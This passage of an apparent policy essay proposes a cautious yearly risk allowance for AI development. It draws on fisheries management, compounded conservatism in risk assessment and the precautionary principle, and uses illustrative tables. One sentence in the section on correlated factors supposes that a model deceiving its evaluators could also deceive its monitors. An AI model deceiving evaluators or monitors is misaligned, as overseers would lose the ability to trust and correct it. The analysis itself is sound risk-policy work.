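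A persistent error makes this worse, because if a regulator underestimates the hazard by half, each year's activity uses twice as much of the allowance as planned. In a fishery, falling fish counts would eventually reveal such a mistake, but no similar signal would show that a risk allowance had been overspent.

Wade could tune the marine mammal rule in advance because biologists had data on how fast whales and seals reproduce. Memarzadeh and colleagues had records from 109 fish stocks. Simulations of AI risk, such as Gan's model of safety research, rely instead on judgements that nobody has been able to compare with outcomes. A regulator could still copy Wade's tests for biased data by simulating a proposed rule under many different hazards, including some far worse than expected, and rejecting the rule if it fails in too many of them. But the regulator would have no data to show whether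 the true hazard lay within the simulated range.

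## What would a cautious spending rule for AI look like, and what would it cost?

A regulator needs a rule it can apply even when it knows little about the remainder or the hazard. One workable rule sets a yearly cap for all AI developers together, in five steps:

1. List the possible values of the remainder and of the hazard per unit of activity, with a probability for each.
2. Choose a criterion that turns those beliefs into the total risk society may still take.
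3. Decide how much of that total to spend in the coming year, and divide it by the hazard per unit to find the permitted activity.
4. During the year, collect near-miss reports, audits of past activity and tests of current models.
5. Subtract the year's risk from every possible value of the remainder, adjust the probabilities to fit the new evidence, and set the next cap.

### One set of beliefs, four caps

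The choice of criterion can matter more than anything the regulator learns in a year. Suppose the remainder is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 percent, and development at the present pace adds 0.05 percentage points of risk a year. As in the cake-eating examples, benefits grow with the square root of the risk spent each year and the discount rate is 3 percent, so the regulator spends 6 percent of the permitted total in the first year. The table gives illustrative calculations, not published figures.

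| Criterion | Total society may spend, points | First-year cap, points | Pace compared with today's | Chance of eventually overspending | Benefits compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average remainder | 0.50 | 0.030 | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Certainty-equivalent stock | 0.33 | 0.020 | 40% | 33% | 82% |
| 95 percent confidence | 0.05 | 0.003 | 6% | 5% | 32% |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | halt | 0% | none |

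Basing the limit on 95 percent confidence instead of the average cuts the permitted risk by 90 percent but the benefits by only 68 percent, because society does the most valuable work first. If all projects were equally valuable, the benefits would also fall by 90 percent.

The stricter criteria depend heavily on how small the remainder might be. If it were equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75 percent, the average would still be 0.5 percent and the certainty-equivalent stock would be 0.375 percent. But the confidence limit and the worst case would both be 0.25 points, five times the confidence limit in the table.

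Uncertainty about the hazard does not change the confidence limit in the table. If every remainder from 0 to 1 percent is equally likely, an expected new risk of 0.05 percentage points gives a 5 percent chance of overspending, however uncertain the hazard is, as long as the new risk cannot exceed 1 percent. Under most other beliefs about the remainder, the regulator would also need to know how widely the hazard might vary.

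After society has spent 0.05 points, the chance that it has overspent is 5 percent, so the 95 percent confidence limit permits no more spending without new evidence. A regulator could easily get this last step of the procedure wrong by assuming, like an oil company whose well is still flowing, that some of the allowance must be left, and then applying the limit afresh. Each round would look cautious, but after 14 rounds society would more likely than not have overspent.

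### When the allowance may already be overspent

The beliefs in the table rule out past overspending, which may be too optimistic. If the risk already taken instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 percent, the mean remainder is still 0.5 percent, but there is a 13.5 percent chance that society has already exceeded its 1 percent allowance.

A planner who budgets using the mean estimate of past risk can still spend 0.5 points, which would raise the chance of having exceeded the allowance from 13.5 to 37 percent. A planner who requires 95 percent confidence of staying within the allowance can spend nothing, because the chance of having already exceeded it is above 5 percent. If beliefs about past risk follow an exponential distribution, that chance reaches 5 percent when the mean estimate is only about a third of the allowance.

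One argument for stopping is that a limit is worthless if society moves it whenever it becomes inconvenient. The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept a risk of extinction now and promise to draw the line later can be persuaded to postpone it repeatedly until extinction is almost certain, so society must draw the line now. This does not rule out an allowance, because an allowance is also a line drawn in advance, and risks that shrink fast enough can continue forever within a finite total. But it is a strong argument against a society carrying on as before once it passes its own limit, because nobody would have reason to expect it to keep to the next one.

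The main argument for continuing to spend the allowance is that past risk is a sunk cost, and the next unit of activity is no more dangerous than before. A commenter on the same post adds that AI development differs from other gambles because, if it succeeds, it could make the world so safe that no further gambles are necessary. The post allows two exceptions to its ban: AI might reduce other extinction risks by at least as much as the risk it adds, or the alternative might be worse than extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship. Developers could easily claim either exception, so a regulator should ask for much stronger evidence than a plausible story.

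Society could also reset the allowance. A permanent stop would deprive later generations of the benefits of AI because earlier ones kept poor records. But if society grants itself a fresh 1 percent after every overrun, it has no limit. Society could instead make each new allowance half the size of the last. The total would then stay below 2 percent however many times it reset, or below 3 percent if society overspent every allowance by half.

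Before choosing among these, society should try to find out whether it has overspent. To lower the chance that it has from 13.5 to 5 percent, it needs evidence that is about three times as likely to appear if society is within its allowance as if it has overspent. A good audit of logs and incidents might provide that.

A stop should also exempt work that lowers total risk. If repairing a flaw in models already in use adds 0.001 points of risk but removes 0.01 points of future risk, developers should repair it even if society has already exceeded its risk allowance. The case for stopping is strongest for work that raises total risk and can wait for the audit.

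### Margins that multiply

The hazard of AI development is usually a product of several factors, such as the chance that a model attempts something harmful, the chance that safeguards miss it, and the chance that the attempt grows into a catastrophe. A cautious assessor might set each factor at its own 95th percentile and multiply them. As in the earlier example that combined a low remainder with a high hazard, the result is above the 95th percentile of the overall hazard, and the excess grows with each added factor. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes this effect, also called "creeping safety".

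The table shows its size when the factors are independent and lognormal, and each has a 95th percentile three times its median. The figures are illustrative and were calculated with the standard formula.

| Number of factors | Product of the 95th percentiles, compared with the median hazard | Confidence this gives | True 95th percentile of the product | Activity permitted, compared with one margin on the total |
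|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 times | 99.0% | 4.7 times | 53% |
| 3 | 27 times | 99.8% | 6.7 times | 25% |
| 4 | 81 times | 99.95% | 9 times | 11% |

With four factors, society would give up almost nine tenths of the activity that its chosen confidence level permits, without having decided to be so cautious and perhaps without ever noticing. Something similar happened in the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the Environmental Protection Agency decided that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal, but then issued guidance on methods and exposure estimates that distorted this decision.

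The remedy is to simulate the total, as in the cyberattack models, and apply one margin to it. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reports that researchers had begun to use such simulations more because they were concerned about uncertainty and hidden caution. A single margin also separates the decision about how cautious to be from the estimate of the danger. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, complain that agencies often combine the two. If one set of assumptions gave a risk of 1 cancer in 100,000 people and another gave 10 in 100,000, most agencies would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be right. If the higher figure had a 10 percent chance of being right, the average risk would be 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of what the agency used.

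But a single margin can be too small if the factors are related. A model that deceives its evaluators might also deceive the systems that monitor it, so two safeguards could fail for the same reason. If the logarithms of three factors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile of their product is about 15 times the median, compared with 6.7 times if they are independent. An assessor who assumed independence would permit more than twice as much activity as the limit allows, with only 88 percent confidence of staying within it. If the factors always rose and fell together, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give the correct 95th percentile for the product.

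Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* warns the Environmental Protection Agency against hastily removing cautious assumptions. The warning applies to AI too, because an excessive margin on the known factors may make up for a danger that nobody has included. A regulator that removes the hidden margins should therefore add an explicit allowance for unknown dangers.

### What the rule rewards

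A confidence limit gives developers a reason to measure risk. Suppose a developer can ask for an audit that will show whether the remainder is above or below 0.5 percent. The next table uses the same beliefs as the comparison of the four criteria, and we assume the developer wants the largest possible total.

| Criterion | Total without an audit, points | After a good result | After a bad result | The developer gains on average if the chance of a good result is |
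|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average remainder | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | above 50% |
| Certainty-equivalent stock | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 | above 33% |
| 95 percent confidence | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.025 | above 5% |

A developer that privately expects a bad result will avoid the audit if the rule is based on the average. If the rule uses the confidence limit instead, the developer will want an audit unless it is almost certain to fail, because the rule allows it almost no risk without one.

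The same incentive encourages a developer to exaggerate how much it knows. In the earlier example with a known remainder of 0.5 percent, the hazard's 95th percentile was ten times its median, and the confidence limit allowed one year of activity at the present pace. If the developer persuades the regulator that the 95th percentile is only three times the median, it gets 3.3 years without showing that its models are any safer. If the wider range was right, the chance of overspending rises from 5 to 22 percent.

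Companies would put pressure on assessors, who may depend on them for access and future work. A regulator could reduce the temptation to give in by setting a minimum width for the range based on the type of evidence, and widening it as the evidence ages, much as advisers to the US west coast fishery council do for fish stocks. It could also test assessors by asking them for 90 percent ranges for things it can soon check, such as the next quarter's count of near misses. In a test of 20 ranges, about 18 should contain the true figure, and a well-calibrated assessor would miss seven or more in only about one test in 400. Passing would show that the assessor is honest about common events, but not that anyone can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

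Regulators can also be too cautious. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, find that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to the harm from drugs it approves, compared with the harm from withholding useful ones, and that fear of blame makes this worse. An AI regulator would face the same temptation, since the public would blame it for a disaster but might never learn that it had delayed a treatment by ten years. Competitors may exploit caution too. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of European farmers who appealed to precaution to hold back American rivals that relied more on genetically modified crops. An AI company that has fallen behind has a similar motive to exaggerate the uncertainty about the leader's models.

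### What society gives up by slowing down

The most obvious drawback of caution is that some benefits arrive late or never. In the comparison of four criteria, following the confidence limit meant giving up about two thirds of the benefits, far more than the 13 percent of five-year services that customers lost under Gan's learn-first policy.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study a planner who decides whether to develop AI that can do all human work. A planner with realistic risk aversion would give up a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might refuse to develop such AI at all if that chance could not fall to zero. The result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer. A planner who refused would in effect set an allowance of zero for this kind of AI, so a society that has chosen an allowance of 1 percent has already rejected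 that position.

The type of benefit also matters. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* summarises work by the economist Chad Jones, who finds that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. This is a reason to prioritise medical research when the cap is tight.

AI might also reduce other dangers. If it could permanently lower the risk from pandemics and nuclear war by 0.01 percentage points a year, a five-year delay would add 0.05 points of risk, the same as a year of AI development at the present pace. Protection from natural disasters is a much weaker reason to hurry. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Removing that danger would take more than 400 years to offset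 one year of AI development. Since an AI allowance does not count reductions in other dangers, society has to consider them when it sets the total allowance.

Rivals can cancel the gain from slowing down. If other developers take on half of the activity that a careful one gives up, and their activity is twice as hazardous per unit, total risk stays the same. If it is three times as hazardous, total risk rises. How long a country can slow down without falling behind depends on its lead, which Gan, following the AI Futures Project, puts at four to eight months for the leading country. If progress is proportional to activity, the confidence limit in the first table would allow about three weeks' worth of normal progress in the first year. Even the cap based on the average would put developers almost five months behind their usual schedule. A strict cap therefore requires either an agreement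 with rivals or a willingness to lose the lead.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how the speed of progress affects state hazard and step hazard, which they call state risk and transition risk. If all the danger is state hazard, faster progress is safer in the long run because society spends less time at each dangerous level. Staying forever at a level with any state hazard makes a catastrophe certain eventually. If society reaches a safe level, it stops adding to the total risk.

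For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the transition risk of a given advance by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change that risk, because each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens. If ζ is above 1, faster progress makes each advance more dangerous, perhaps because researchers have less time to learn from the previous one.

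The next table combines both kinds of danger, using invented numbers. In this example, an advance that leads to a safe state takes ten years at the present pace. Until then, the state hazard is 0.02 points a year, and the steps add 0.3 points in total at the present pace.

| Speed compared with today's | Years needed | State hazard, points | Total risk if speed does not affect the steps (ζ = 1) | Total risk if doubling the speed doubles the danger of each step (ζ = 2) |
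|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Present | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Half | 20 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Quarter | 40 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

When ζ is 2, the safest speed is about 82 percent of today's, with a total risk of 0.49 points. A planner who slowed to a quarter of today's speed to be cautious would incur much more risk than the mean remainder of 0.5 percent. But if the state hazard were only 0.005 points a year, half speed would cut the total risk from 0.35 to 0.25 points. Whether society should slow down therefore depends on the danger of keeping today's models in use as well as the danger of building new ones.

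A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high, partly because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In one example from the 2024 version, which assumes that governments respond to danger in the best possible way, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 to about 66 percent. The 2024 version also notes that some safety measures, such as testing city wastewater for new diseases, can cover many experiments at once, while others, such as laboratory safety equipment, protect only one at a time. Faster progress is more likely to reduce risk where safety measures can be shared.

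Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the conclusion can reverse if safety improves with time rather than with technology. In their example, safety tools improve at a fixed pace, so faster technological progress brings dangerous capabilities before the tools are ready and can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI may fit this example better than the main model. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an earlier version of the paper, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the work of building unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making AI safe. If so, adding people and money speeds up the dangerous work more than the protective work.

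An allowance with an end date also gives the regulator a reason to push risk past that date. Suppose today's models carry a state hazard of 0.02 points a year and the next generation 0.04. Over ten years, staying with today's models adds 0.2 points, while switching after five years adds 0.3, plus the danger of the switch. The regulator can improve its record by delaying the switch, but if society has to pass through that generation to reach safety, the next regulator will face the danger instead. Each regulator should therefore publish an estimate of the risk it expects to leave for the next period.

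### When precaution forbids every option

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires society to regulate an activity that might do serious harm, even without proof that it will. Sunstein objects that every option carries some risk, so the principle ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people focus on some dangers and overlook others. For example, they notice losses more than forgone gains and assume nature is harmless.

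An allowance at first avoids this objection because it permits some risk. But a limit that requires 95 percent confidence of being within the allowance fails in the way Sunstein describes when the chance that society has already exceeded its allowance is above 5 percent. Continuing breaks the limit, and so does halting, because confidence is already too low and the models in use keep adding to the risk.

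Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends precaution but rejects several common replies to this objection. One is to apply the principle only to dangers supported by a minimum amount of evidence. This fails when there is that much evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm. Another is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. But regulating is also an action, so a government that causes harm by regulating breaks the duty not to cause harm.

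Steel's own answer is proportionality, which has two parts, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend a precaution that it also forbids. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. For AI, consistency means that the regulator cannot assume a halt is safe. If every option breaks the limit, the regulator needs a fallback, and the natural one is to choose the option that adds the least risk. If several options keep within the limit, the regulator should choose the one that gives up the fewest benefits.

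The reviewer objects that Steel would build precaution into the scientific research, the regulator's decision and the government's instructions to the regulator, and so count the same harm two or three times. This is the same problem of compounded margins, but across institutions. An AI regulator can avoid it by asking assessors for their honest range of estimates and adding the margin itself.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle, under which society should avoid the worst case if it cannot assign probabilities, cares little about what it would gain by taking the risk, and faces a credible threat of catastrophe. Steel replies that almost any sensible rule would lead to the same choice in such an easy case. Sunstein agrees in a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, that the principle risks being trivial, and adds that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also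 mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. A society facing many possible catastrophes could also spend everything on preventing one and have nothing left for lesser but almost certain harms.

Sunstein accepts worst-case reasoning in some cases. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise. The answers can differ between AI activities. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon is irreversible, and most users could get similar benefits through a service that the company monitors. A regulator could reasonably apply the worst-case rule to that decision and a less strict rule to a medical research model that the company can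 withdraw.
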